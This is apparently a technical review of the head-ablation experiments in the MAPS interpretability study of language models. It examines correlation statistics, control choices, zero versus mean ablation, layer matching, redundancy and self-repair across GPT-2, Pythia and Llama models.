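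A more serious problem is that almost all heads score zero. The exceptions can be counted from the ablation experiment, in which Elhelo and Geva removed heads in order of static score until none with a score above zero was left, unless they first reached a fixed limit or an accuracy of zero. For country to capital in Llama 3.1 8B, they ran out of heads with a score above zero after removing 19. The other 1,005 heads, or 98%, did not map a single country to its capital. For products and their makers, only 12 heads scored above zero.

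With data of this shape, a high correlation can arise even when the two scores don't agree on which active heads are stronger. Take a model of 1,000 heads in which 980 score zero on both measures. In the remaining 20, each score is either 0.2 or 0.4, and each of the four possible combinations occurs in five heads. The correlation between the static and dynamic scores is zero among those 20 heads, but Pearson's coefficient over all 1,000 is 0.90. In this example, the static score can be used to find the active heads, which is useful, but not to rank them.

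A rank correlation over all heads would not help. In the example it would be even higher, 1.00 after rounding, because nearly all the differences in rank are between the 20 active heads and the 980 tied at zero. A rank correlation over only the heads with a static score above zero would be informative. It would show whether heads with higher static scores also write the answer more often, and one or two extreme heads would not dominate the result.

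For someone who wants to use the labels, a hit rate among the top heads would be a more direct measure. Five heads in Llama 3.1 8B pass the 15% threshold for country to capital. The published tables don't show how many of these five also write the capital for at least 15% of countries when their attention is free, or how many other heads do so but were missed by MAPS. The data behind the tables must contain both numbers.

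Elhelo and Geva report a correlation among labelled heads in one case, for 15 name-copying heads in GPT-2 small that earlier work had not identified. With attention restricted to the name, these heads' static and dynamic scores have a correlation of 0.94. A large group of heads scoring zero can't have produced this correlation, so the static score does seem to rank name-copying heads properly. However, it ranks them by what they write when they attend to the name, and at least one of the 15 scores far lower when its attention is unrestricted.

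### Names with more than one token

The table M has a row for "France" but none for "South Korea", which takes at least two tokens. If the static score describes an operation on countries, it should also predict what heads do with countries that have no row in M. Elhelo and Geva tested this on 11 relations, using new pairs whose source words or names all have several tokens. They kept the static scores from the single-token lists, ran the first template on GPT-2 xl and the two Pythia models, and recalculated the correlations. For country to capital, there were 30 new pairs in Pythia and 34 in GPT-2 xl.

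There are 64 combinations of relation, model and condition, leaving out last letters in GPT-2 xl, where no head had a static score above 0.05. In 53 of them, the correlation for the new pairs was higher than for the single tokens or at most 0.05 lower. In the other 11, it fell by up to 0.13 but stayed at 0.63 or above. The correlation for country to capital hardly changed. In Pythia 12B, it went from 0.94 to 0.93 with restricted attention and from 0.85 to 0.87 with free attention. The largest drop was for following years in GPT-2 xl, from 0.95 to 0.82 with restricted attention.

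The 53 cases in which the correlation stayed the same include some in which it was low. For name copying in Pythia 12B with free attention, it was 0.38 for single tokens and 0.33 for longer names. For last letters in the same model, it went from 0.11 to 0.09. In both cases, the static score predicted little for single tokens and equally little for longer ones. The 0.38 is also well below the 0.57 that name copying reached over all four templates, so even changing the few words before the name affects the agreement.

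Where the correlations are high, they extend the earlier result to names whose parts the model has to combine. For "South Korea", earlier heads have to add information about "South" to the residual stream at "Korea". The test can't fully confirm that they do, because the last token often narrows the name to a few candidates. A head that promotes both Seoul and Pyongyang whenever its input contains "Korea" would get a hit for South Korea even if that input contained no information about "South".

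## Does removing the high-scoring heads damage the matching task?

If the heads with high static scores for the country-to-capital relation supply the capitals, removing them should stop the model from correctly completing "The capital of France is". Elhelo and Geva tested such predictions by ablating heads in all their models except Phi-2.

### Removing heads in order of score

Each of the 13 relations has its own task prompt. Three prompts contain only the question: "The capital of s is", "The official language of s is" and "A s is a kind of". The other ten begin with two to five worked examples, such as "1300-> 1301; 1000-> 1001; s->" for the following-year relation. Each pair in a relation's list gives one test question, and accuracy is the share of questions for which the model produces the target.

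For each relation, they ranked the heads by static score and set the outputs of the top i heads to zero, measuring accuracy as i increased. They went up to

n = min(number of heads with φ_R(M) > 0, cap)

where the cap was 250 heads for Llama 3.1 70B and 150 for the others. If accuracy reached zero earlier, they stopped there. Their tables give the accuracy at the end of this process.

The ablation zeroed each head only at the last position of the prompt. In "The capital of France is", the head is zeroed at "is" but still writes as usual at "France". Unlike the correlation experiment, the ablation tests heads where the model has to give its answer.

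For the random-head control, they removed the same number of heads from the rest of the model, repeated this five times and averaged the results. For the control tasks, they removed the relation's own heads and tested the model on up to five other relations. They skipped a relation if too few pairs remained after tokenizer filtering or if the intact model got less than 10% of the questions right. This left 52 combinations of model and relation.

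### Results in five models

The table shows accuracy before and after removal of the relation's highest-scoring heads. A dash means that there was no test.

| Relation | GPT-2 xl | Pythia 6.9B | Pythia 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.88 → 0.00 | 0.97 → 0.00 | 0.97 → 0.00 | 0.89 → 0.22 | 0.84 → 0.29 |
| Country to language | 0.96 → 0.08 | 0.97 → 0.08 | 1.00 → 0.08 | 0.98 → 0.49 | 0.96 → 0.90 |
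| Object to superclass | 0.71 → 0.32 | 0.78 → 0.37 | 0.78 → 0.39 | 0.74 → 0.66 | 0.79 → 0.76 |
| Product by company | 0.40 → 0.08 | – | – | 0.54 → 0.51 | 0.67 → 0.64 |
| Name copying | 0.76 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 0.03 | 1.00 → 0.24 | 1.00 → 0.13 | 0.99 → 0.05 |
| Copying | 0.99 → 0.69 | 1.00 → 0.07 | 1.00 → 0.68 | 1.00 → 0.06 | 0.97 → 0.68 |
| Word to first letter | 0.18 → 0.16 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 0.91 → 0.34 | 1.00 → 0.02 | 1.00 → 0.92 |
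| Word to last letter | – | – | – | – | 0.92 → 0.76 |
| Year to following year | 0.53 → 0.00 | 0.73 → 0.00 | 0.92 → 0.00 | – | – |
| Adjective to comparative | – | 0.52 → 0.00 | 0.91 → 0.20 | 0.98 → 0.91 | 0.98 → 0.85 |
| Verb to past tense | 0.40 → 0.18 | 0.43 → 0.03 | 0.22 → 0.04 | 0.70 → 0.27 | – |
| Noun to pronoun | 0.71 → 0.53 | 0.68 → 0.37 | 0.88 → 0.46 | 0.98 → 0.98 | 0.98 → 0.98 |
| English to Spanish | – | – | – | 0.94 → 0.97 | 0.91 → 0.85 |

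Elhelo and Geva express these changes as percentages of the starting accuracy. For capitals in Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell from 0.89 to 0.22, a drop of 67 percentage points, which they report as 75% (0.67 / 0.89). A low starting accuracy can make a small change look large. In Pythia 12B, they report a drop of 84% on the past-tense task, but accuracy fell by only 18 points. They also write that accuracy on the control tasks in Pythia 12B fell by at most 33%, a figure that comes from a task on which accuracy went from 0.03 to 0.02. The largest fall in points among these control tasks was 29, from 0.92 to 0.63.

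Removing the high-scoring heads cut the model's accuracy by at least half in 32 of the 52 tests. Removing random heads lowered it by ten points or more in only three, so the number of heads removed can't explain most of the damage. This comparison doesn't control for layer, however, because the random heads came from all layers while relation heads are mostly in the middle and upper ones.

A few of the apparent successes are weaker than they look. For comparatives in Pythia 6.9B, removing random heads was enough to halve accuracy, from 0.52 to 0.25. For past tenses in GPT-2 xl, removing the relation heads lowered accuracy to 0.18, while removing random heads left it at 0.38 on average. But the standard deviation across the random draws was 0.18, so the relation-head result is only about one standard deviation below the random average. Five draws are too few to settle such a case, because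 even if the relation heads were no different from others, removing them would do more damage than all five random draws one time in six.

Most of the failures are in the Llama models. Accuracy fell by less than ten points in 12 tests, 11 of them among the 22 tests on Llama. Size alone does not explain this, because Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B both have 1,024 heads. Elhelo and Geva acknowledge that the drops in Llama are often smaller, but add that they exceed both the random and the control baselines in 9 of 11 relations. This matches the table for Llama 3.1 8B. One of the nine is product by company, where accuracies of 0.54 and 0.51 correspond to 21 and 20 correct answers out of 39.

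Country to capital is the clearest success. Accuracy collapsed in every model when the high-scoring heads were removed, while removing random heads changed it by at most three points. The control tasks were unaffected. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing 19 heads, or 2% of the total, reduced the number of correct capitals from 40 to 10 out of 45. The next table covers this relation and eight less clear cases. "Labelled" heads are those that pass the 15% threshold.

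| Model and relation | Heads removed | Labelled heads | Target task | Target task, random heads removed | Control tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 xl, capital | 38 | 60 | 0.88 → 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.71 → 0.72 |
| Pythia 6.9B, capital | 45 | 26 | 0.97 → 0.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Pythia 12B, capital | 75 | 31 | 0.97 → 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89 → 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, capital | 19 | 5 | 0.89 → 0.22 | 0.91 | 0.87 → 0.87 |
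| Llama 3.1 70B, capital | 118 | 26 | 0.84 → 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.93 → 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, copying | 150 | 2 | 1.00 → 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.95 → 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, first letter | 150 | 15 | 1.00 → 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.96 → 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, superclass | 34 | 0 | 0.74 → 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.79 → 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Spanish | 54 | 3 | 0.94 → 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.95 → 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, pronoun | 35 | 8 | 0.98 → 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 → 0.98 |
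| Llama 3.1 70B, language | 133 | 28 | 0.96 → 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.92 → 0.92 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, copying | 250 | 1 | 0.97 → 0.68 | 0.97 | 0.97 → 0.75 |
| GPT-2 xl, superclass | 99 | 17 | 0.71 → 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.41 |

The results for capitals show that the model needs these heads, as a group, to name capitals, but not that each head maps every country to its own capital. Removing a head that promotes the same ten capitals for every country would also do damage, by making all ten less likely. The model's wrong answers could help separate the two cases. If the model answered "Cairo" for France after the removal, it would have lost the match between country and capital. If it answered with a word that isn't a city, it might only have lost a general tendency to name capitals. The published tables give accuracy but not the wrong answers.

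### Damage to other tasks

However, in 11 of the 45 tests that included control tasks, average accuracy on those tasks fell by ten points or more. Removing the first-letter heads from Llama 3.1 8B lowered the average over five control tasks from 0.96 to 0.67, with a standard deviation of 0.33. A spread that wide is possible only if accuracy on at least one of the five tasks fell to about 0.4 or lower. In Llama 3.1 70B, removing the copying heads lowered accuracy by 29 points on copying and 22 on the control tasks, so the damage was hardly specific to copying.

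The remaining seven tests had no control task. These were copying, country to language and past tense in both GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B, and name copying in Pythia 6.9B. Another 11 tests had only one control task, which was sometimes useless. For example, the only control for past tense in Pythia 12B started at an accuracy of 0.03, so removing heads could hardly lower it.

The gaps result from how Elhelo and Geva chose the control tasks. A control relation had to share fewer than 15% of the target relation's heads, and the model's starting accuracy on the two tasks had to be within 20 points to make them comparable in difficulty. The limit on shared heads makes sense if one wants to test MAPS as a map of the model, because removing a head that performs two operations should damage both tasks.

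But the first rule also excludes the tasks that the removal is most likely to damage. The best comparison for "The capital of France is" would be "The official language of France is", which is completed by a different fact about the same country. If removing the capital heads damaged both answers equally, "country to capital" would be too narrow a label for those heads. But the two relations probably share too many heads to serve as controls for each other, since many heads in GPT-2 medium qualify for both. A stable control score therefore means that the removal did not damage tasks for which MAPS had already predicted little overlap.

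Even with this favourable choice, the prediction sometimes failed. One reason may be that the rule compares only relation heads, while the experiment also removed many others. For first letters in Llama 3.1 8B, only 15 of the 150 removed heads pass the threshold, and the other 135 could include heads that the control tasks need.

Other ablation studies have also had trouble showing task-specific damage. *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks* tested three open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on eight tasks that involve extracting facts from company filings. For each task, the study removed the heads most involved in retrieval and tested the model on all eight. The damage spread widely across tasks within each model, and some of the same tasks collapsed in different models. Some tasks are apparently fragile whichever heads are removed, so a result can depend on whether the control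 task is a fragile one. In GPT-2 small, *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) found five heads whose removal did more harm than removing random heads, but their specificity to the task was not robust.

An experiment could avoid having to choose control tasks by removing each relation's heads in turn and testing the model on all 13 tasks, including those that share many of the removed heads. The results would show whether damage to the other tasks rises with the number of shared heads, as MAPS predicts.

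### Most of the removed heads had no label

The ablation removed heads with any score above zero, not only those that met the 15% threshold. For capitals in Llama 3.1 8B, a head could be removed for getting one of 45 countries right. For copying, it could be removed for getting one of 450 words right, a score of 0.2%. Longer lists give weak heads more chances to score above zero, which may be one reason the copying and first-letter tests reached the cap.

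As a result, most of the experiment does not test the label. For copying in Llama 3.1 8B, Elhelo and Geva removed 150 heads, 2 of which passed the threshold. Accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.06, but we can't tell from these figures whether the two labelled heads caused most of the damage, some of it or none. For object to superclass in the same model, no head passed the threshold, so all 34 heads they removed were unlabelled, and the small drop in accuracy is not evidence about relation heads.

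Capitals in GPT-2 xl are the one exception among the 52 tests. Removing the 38 highest-scoring heads reduced accuracy to zero, and all 38 were labelled, since 60 heads pass the threshold for this relation. Removing labelled heads alone was therefore enough to destroy the ability, while the random control was at 0.86 and one control task was unharmed. This is the experiment's best evidence that a label can identify heads the model needs, but it covers only one relation in the smallest model.

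The same test could be done for every relation without new experiments, because Elhelo and Geva measured accuracy at each step of the removal. Accuracy could be plotted against the number of heads removed. If the score has high causal validity, the curve should fall steeply while the highest-scoring heads are being removed and then flatten out. A curve that stays level until the hundredth head would mean that the labelled heads matter little and that the damage comes from the accumulated loss of weak heads.

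The final accuracies suggest that high scores do not guarantee large effects. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best copying head has a static score of only 18%, yet copying accuracy collapses when the heads are removed, whereas the best head for comparatives scores 60% and accuracy on that task falls by 7 points. Across the 11 relations tested, the fall in accuracy has a correlation of about 0.4 with the best head's score and about 0.6 with the number of heads removed. Both figures are very uncertain with so few relations, but they provide no evidence that a relation with a strong head is especially easy to damage.

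### Choosing and testing on the same pairs

Elhelo and Geva used the same pairs to choose the heads and to test the model. The 45 countries used to choose which heads to remove from Llama 3.1 8B were also the 45 in the test questions. Testing on the data used for selection usually makes a result look better than it is.

The problem is milder here than in many studies because the static score is computed from the weights alone, so heads were not selected for how much their removal hurt accuracy. But every head in the set promotes at least one of the test's answers, and some may do so by accident. For example, a head might promote "Paris" for France because it promotes famous places after most words. Removing that head would lower accuracy on the listed countries, but the drop would not be evidence that the head performs a general operation on countries.

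The usual remedy is to choose the heads with one part of the data and test them on another. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) does this when it looks for heads sensitive to the relation in a factual question. It divides its examples into five parts, selects heads and their random counterparts with four, tests them on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set. For MAPS, one would choose the heads with 36 countries and test on the other 9. If the heads perform the operation, removing them should lower accuracy about as much for the 9 as for the 36.

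Elhelo and Geva also had a set of countries with longer names that they had not used to calculate the static scores. They could have tested both new facts and longer names by removing the capital heads and asking for, say, the capital of South Korea, but they used these country-capital pairs only to compare scores.

### Why did some removals do no harm?

The clearest nulls are English to Spanish and noun to pronoun in Llama 3.1 8B, and country to language in Llama 3.1 70B comes close. The best heads for these relations score 29%, 57% and 67%, and the last two are higher than the 49% of the best capital head in Llama 3.1 8B, so low static scores don't explain these results. All three removals ended below the cap, so they included every head with a score above zero.

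The most common explanation is redundancy, in which other heads can do the same job. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) suggests that translation models develop redundant heads during training, which would explain why changing some heads has no effect. In the Llama cases, however, any backup heads must have static scores of zero. Such heads might rank "gato" 40th for "cat", which is high among 130,000 tokens but outside the top 25 that MAPS counts. Many of them together could make "gato" the model's answer. Others might reactivate or strengthen their output only when the usual heads are missing, a form of self-repair. In either case, redundancy would explain the model's accuracy, but MAPS would have missed heads that can do the task.

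The feed-forward blocks are another candidate, because the experiment left all of them intact. A head might copy "France" to the last position, where a later feed-forward block turns it into "French". MAPS would classify that head as a copying head and find nothing about the language in its weights. According to *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026), earlier studies found that models recall facts through several mechanisms whose effects add up, and that much of the information specific to a relation is in feed-forward neurons. If heads and feed-forward blocks both raise the right answer's score, removing the heads could lower that score without changing accuracy, because the answer could still rank first.

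Some evidence makes it less likely that the feed-forward blocks perform the whole operation. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) studied Gemma-2-27B, a Google model, on problems that ask for a capital or a telephone calling code after several examples. The study replaced the output of individual components with their output on a different problem and measured how much the answer changed. At the last position, the feed-forward blocks had fairly small effects compared with the attention heads. However, the model and the task were different, and blocks at earlier positions could still contribute.

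The prompt itself offers a good explanation for the pronoun result. The prompt, "mother-> she; father-> he; tribe-> they; actress-> she; apartment-> it; s->", already contains all four pronouns that the model is likely to need. For "Anna", the model can find a similar earlier word, such as "actress", and copy the pronoun that follows it. This requires a head that attends to the right example and copies the pronoun, rather than one whose VO matrix turns "Anna" into "she". However, the Pythia models and GPT-2 xl lost between 18 and 42 points on the same prompt, so copying alone was evidently not enough for them. A prompt without examples would show whether Llama needs its pronoun heads when it has no pronouns to copy.

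This explanation does not apply to the other two cases. The three examples in the Spanish prompt translate "apartment", "computer" and "tribe", which help with the word for "cat" only by showing that the task is translation. The language prompt has no examples.

The position of the ablation could also matter. The experiment zeroed the heads only at "is", so the same heads might already have written "French" into the stream at "France", and a copying head could then carry it to the last position. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) cites earlier work in which heads in the upper layers extracted the requested fact from the subject of the sentence. That finding fits the successful removals for capitals but doesn't show how much of the fact was already present at the subject. Zeroing the same heads at every position would directly test whether the position matters.

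A null result could also occur if removing the heads had two opposite effects that cancelled out. *Causal Head Gating*, a method that learns a gate for each head according to its effect on a task, divides the heads of Llama 3 models into those that help, those that interfere and those that are irrelevant. The 54 heads removed for Spanish could include both helpful and interfering ones. The gain from 0.94 to 0.97 is only one more correct word out of 34, which is too small to count as evidence for this.

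### Tests on other models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the MAPS ablation on open-weight models released in 2025 or 2026. Access to code or hardware is unlikely to be the obstacle, since Elhelo and Geva released their code and ran everything except the Llama 3.1 70B experiments on a single 80 GB GPU. Until someone repeats the experiment, we cannot tell whether the weaker results in Llama are peculiar to that family or typical of newer models.

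The nearest later experiments did not use MAPS to choose their heads. *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) scored the heads of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by their importance to eight broad functions, including retrieval, knowledge recall and mathematical calculation. It then masked either the highest-ranked heads or the same number of random ones, and reports that each function depends on a small group of heads. This supports the idea that a few heads can matter a great deal in a Llama model, but "knowledge recall" is much broader than matching a country to its capital.

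*Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) comes closer to testing what can be read from the VO matrices. A task vector is a vector that makes a model perform a task, such as naming antonyms, when it is added to the residual stream. The study tested whether the weights alone could reproduce this effect by passing task vectors through the VO matrices of the affected heads and adding the results to the stream. They could in four models, including Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-32B, but not in three others. In all seven models, removing the most important heads weakened the effect far more than removing random heads. So in three models the heads were necessary for the effect, even though their VO matrices alone did not reproduce it.

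Removing a larger group of heads can leave too few for a separate control group, a problem that the MAPS experiment mostly avoided. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) used weights to divide models into groups of connected heads and then removed whole groups. In Pythia 2.8B, the group contained 443 of the 1,024 heads, including more than half of the heads in each of 17 layers. Those layers had too few other heads for a separate control, so the one used shared 222 heads with the group, and removing the control destroyed 90.5% of the effect under study. The largest MAPS removal from a model with 1,024 heads took out 150, which left enough for a control with no heads in common.

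## Which flaws in a head-removal test can produce a false result?

A head-removal test can produce a false positive, which makes a head look necessary for a task when it isn't, or makes general damage look specific to the task. It can also produce a false negative, which makes a head that the model relies on look unimportant. The kind of error a flaw can cause limits which results it could explain. A flaw that only hides damage can't explain why Llama 3.1 8B lost three quarters of its correct answers on capitals, and one that only exaggerates damage can't explain why the same model kept its performance on pronouns.

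### Zeroing numbers that don't belong to the head

In GPT-2 small, each of a layer's 12 heads produces 64 numbers. The code joins these into a list of 768 and multiplies the list by the output matrix. Removing one head requires zeroing its 64 numbers before the multiplication. After the multiplication, each of the 768 numbers is a sum over all 12 heads, so zeroing 64 of them deletes a small part of every head's output and leaves most of the target head's output in place.

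A test fails to remove a head if it zeroes part of the layer's output after the output matrix has combined the heads. Suppose a layer has two heads that produce one number each. The first produces 3 and the second produces 1, and the output matrix turns them into 3 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1) = (4, 2). Removing the first head should leave (1, −1). Zeroing the first number of the result instead leaves (0, 2), and the 2 still contains contributions from both heads.

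In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Juli Huang found this error in existing code and measured its consequences. GPT-2 small was given four random words, a full stop and the first three words again, and had to supply the fourth. Huang removed each of the model's 144 heads with both methods. The two sets of effects had a correlation of only 0.057, and none of the five heads that looked most important under one method were in the top five under the other. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001, again with no overlap in the top five. This error can cause both false positives and false negatives, because the effect recorded for a head has almost nothing to do with that head.

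An automatic check can catch the error before an experiment starts. Huang's code checks that the intervention changes only the chosen head's part of the input to the output matrix, and that switching off the intervention restores the original output exactly.

Elhelo and Geva write that they set the heads' outputs to zero, but that description doesn't specify where in the code they did so. Their results make it unlikely that they put the zeros in the wrong place. Misplaced zeros would delete arbitrary parts of a layer's output, so they would be unlikely to destroy Llama 3.1 8B's performance on the capitals task while leaving its average accuracy on five other tasks unchanged.

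### Controls that don't match the removed heads

The damage from removing a head depends partly on its layer. Every later layer builds on an early head's output, so removing that head can disrupt a task even if the head has no specific role in it. If the selected heads come from sensitive layers and the random ones from all layers, the comparison can produce a false positive.

Huang tested for this by choosing five heads on half of the copying examples and testing them on the other half. Removing one of the five heads lowered the model's log probability for the right answer by an average of 0.412 nats (natural-log units), equivalent to cutting the probability by about a third. For 1,000 random sets of five heads, the average was 0.029 nats.

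Four of the selected heads were in the first two layers. Huang therefore drew another 1,000 sets, this time replacing each selected head with a different head from the same layer. The average rose to 0.051 nats, but none of these sets did as much damage as the selected heads. The second control required no new runs of the model, because Huang had already measured the effect of every head.

The heads' layers mattered more in an experiment from *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) on a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters. Removing six selected heads lowered accuracy on a copying task from 16.1% to 0.85%. Removing random heads from the same layers lowered it to 10.6%, so more than a third of the first drop may not have depended on which heads Xu selected from those layers.

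The MAPS ablation is open to this flaw because Elhelo and Geva didn't match the random heads by layer. The mismatch could have made the random control either too lenient or too strict. If removing early heads, few of which are relation heads, does the most general damage, as Huang's results hint, then the control was stricter than a layer-matched one would have been. The control tasks also offer some protection, since removing heads from a sensitive layer should harm those tasks too, and removing the relation heads for capitals didn't.

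In a layer-matched rerun on the Llama models, the control heads should come from the same layer as the selected heads but should not share value weights with them. Heads that share value weights are often matched to the same relation, so a control head from the same group might perform the operation under test. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) still uses the weaker control, comparing its selected heads with five random draws from the whole model.

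Even a layer-matched control doesn't show that the damage is specific to the task. Huang subtracted each head's effect on simple addition problems from its effect on copying. In GPT-2 small, the difference was 0.139 nats for the five selected heads and 0.011 for random ones, but about 8% of the random sets had a difference at least as large as the selected heads' (p = 0.078). In a single planned rerun with 500 examples per task, the difference fell to 0.056 nats and p rose to 0.274. The five heads clearly affect copying, but they may also affect much else. In DistilGPT2, the same test did find a task-specific effect, with a difference of 0.492 nats (p = 0.001).

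### Replacing a head's output with zero

A head's output can be split into its average over many texts, μ, and a part that varies with the text x:

o(x) = μ + δ(x)

Zero ablation removes both parts. If later layers depend on μ, removing it can damage the model even when the head contributes no information about the text. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) cites researcher Neel Nanda's example of a head that always adds 100 to the residual stream. The head's output is the same for every text, but setting it to zero could still ruin the result.

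Researchers have several alternatives. The table draws on the definitions in Li and Janson (2024), *Optimal ablation for interpretability*.

| Ablation | What replaces the head's output | Example for "The capital of France is" |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | The head writes nothing |
| Mean | Its average over a set of texts | The head writes its average over all the countries |
| Resample | Its output on a randomly drawn text | The head writes what it wrote for some other prompt |
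| Counterfactual | Its output on a matched text | The head writes what it wrote for "The capital of Egypt is" |
| Optimal | A constant chosen to do the least damage | The head writes the same fixed vector for every country |

Zeroing also made unimportant components harder to discard in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), which cuts a model down to the parts needed for one task. With zero ablation, the reduced model had to keep more components to perform well. The paper's explanation is that zeroing an irrelevant component can give later, relevant ones an input unlike any they received in training. Zero ablation therefore mainly produces false positives.

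Mean ablation disrupts the model less than zero ablation does, but it can miss a head's effect. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of heads in reasoning models, tried several forms of mean ablation and found that they often barely distinguished between groups of heads. The study used zero ablation instead and treated a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the head's complete output. Zero ablation supports that claim, but most people would draw a stronger one from the result.

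For MAPS, mean ablation would also help distinguish heads whose output depends on the country from heads that write the same thing every time, which zeroing can't do. One head in the earlier toy examples wrote (1.5, 1) for both France and Egypt, promoting both Paris and Cairo every time. Mean ablation would change nothing there, because the head's average output is also (1.5, 1). The other toy head wrote (2, 0) for France and (1.5, 1) for Egypt. Replacing both outputs with their average, (1.75, 0.5), would erase the difference between the countries.

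If Elhelo and Geva replaced each head's output with its average over all the country prompts, a loss of accuracy would mean that the heads had supplied information about the particular country. With zero ablation, the loss could also come from removing a general push towards capitals. A counterfactual ablation would test this more directly by replacing the capital heads' outputs on the France prompt with their outputs on the Egypt prompt. If the model then answered "Cairo", the heads would have carried the country's identity into the answer.

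The size of the disturbance from zeroing also varies from prompt to prompt. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, express this on a scale for pairs of texts with opposite answers, such as a true statement and its false counterpart. Let a be the strength of a component's signal on the text in question, a′ its strength on the counterpart, and m the midpoint between them. Replacing the signal with a value v gives a dose of

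λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

The dose is +1 for the normal signal, 0 for the midpoint and −1 for the counterpart's signal. If the signal is 1 for the true statement and −1 for the false one, zero is the midpoint, and zeroing removes only the information about truth. But if the signals are 5 and 3, zero has a dose of −4. Zeroing then pushes the component far beyond its value for a false statement, and the model may react to a signal it would never normally receive.

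Zero ablation could have distorted the results in MAPS, because Elhelo and Geva used no other kind of ablation and in some tests zeroed 250 heads at once. Their random control partly addresses this problem, since zeroing random heads was equally unnatural and rarely did much harm. But the comparison is fair only if the two sets of heads normally write vectors of similar size, and the static score doesn't take size into account. If relation heads write longer vectors than most, zeroing them disturbs the model more.

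### Counting only right and wrong answers

Measuring only accuracy can produce a false negative, because accuracy falls only when another token overtakes the correct one. Suppose a removal lowers the probability of "Paris" from 0.90 to 0.40, and no other token exceeds 0.40. The model still answers "Paris", so accuracy doesn't change, but the log-probability falls by 0.81 nats, about twice the average effect of Huang's five heads.

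The problem is greatest when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. In Huang's experiments, GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying questions right and none of the addition problems, so removing a head could not lower its accuracy on addition. Removal could still lower the mean log-probability of the correct sum, which was −7.44, equivalent to a probability of about 1 in 1,700.

If removing heads harms the control task without changing its accuracy, the removal will falsely appear to affect only the target task. Huang could compare copying with addition only because the log-probability still changed on both tasks.

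The MAPS ablation clearly could have missed real effects, because it measured only accuracy. In 17 of the 52 tests, the intact model started at 98% or higher. These include the pronoun tests in both Llama models, where accuracy stayed at 98%. In those two tests, removing the heads may have done nothing, or it may have made the models much less sure of the right pronoun. Log-probabilities would distinguish these possibilities, and a rerun could record them with almost no extra computation, since a model already computes them to choose its answer.

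Continuous measures can also mislead if a few examples dominate the average. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) found that removing a head sometimes caused a very large error on a few examples. The study therefore used the median instead of the mean, which made its ranking of heads more stable. Publishing the change for each country would be better than publishing either the mean or the median, especially with only 45 countries in the list.

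### Heads that share the work

If several heads contribute to an answer, removing one may have little effect even though the group is essential. In that case, testing heads one at a time gives false negatives. Xu demonstrated this in a 51-million-parameter model trained on simple stories mixed with short texts that state a secret code and later ask for it. Four of the 16 first-layer heads attended strongly to the place where the code had appeared. Xu zeroed these four heads one at a time and then together.

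| First-layer heads removed | Accuracy on the code |
|---|---|
| None | 0.843 |
| Head 3 | 0.831 |
| Head 6 | 0.807 |
| Head 14 | 0.772 |
| Head 15 | 0.596 |
| All four | 0.151 |
| Four control heads | 0.847 |
| All 16 heads | 0.129 |

Head 15 has a substantial effect by itself, but someone testing one head at a time could easily dismiss the other three. The four separate drops add up to 37 percentage points, while removing the heads together causes a drop of 69. The last row shows the most damage that removing heads from this layer can do, and the four heads account for nearly all of it.

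The damage was also specific to the code. Removing the four heads raised the model's average loss on ordinary text from 1.71 to 1.82, and removing the control heads raised it almost as much, to 1.80. Removing all 16 heads raised it to 3.96. The other 12 heads therefore matter a great deal for ordinary text but hardly at all for the code.

In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a review of such experiments, Kadem and Zheng (2026) trace the problem to the common assumption that a component's effect doesn't depend on which other components are present. When two heads do the same job, each looks unimportant if removed alone but important if both are removed. They conclude that importance can depend on how components interact, so a head may have no fixed importance of its own.

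In the MAPS test, Elhelo and Geva removed the identified heads as a group, which largely protects the result against redundancy among those heads. The result could still be false if components they left in place duplicate what the removed heads do.

### Components that react to the removal

In Xu's model, removing a single head may have had only a small effect because the other three heads worked as before. With self-repair, the remaining components instead change their outputs, which offsets part of the loss. This also leads to false negatives, because the final answer changes less than it would if those components had stayed the same.

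McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they removed one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that encourages redundancy by randomly switching off parts of a network during training.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single heads. They compared a head's direct effect on the correct token's score with the change in that score when they replaced the head's output. If a head directly adds 2 points but the score falls by only 1.2, other parts of the model have made up the remaining 0.8. They found incomplete repair for many heads in later layers. Because they used resample ablation, the repair can't be just a reaction to zeroed outputs.

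Some of the heads studied were in the last layer, with no attention or feed-forward layers after them to compensate for their removal. The final layer normalization can still partly compensate. Removing a head's output may shorten the residual stream vector, and normalization then scales up what remains, including other contributions to the right answer.

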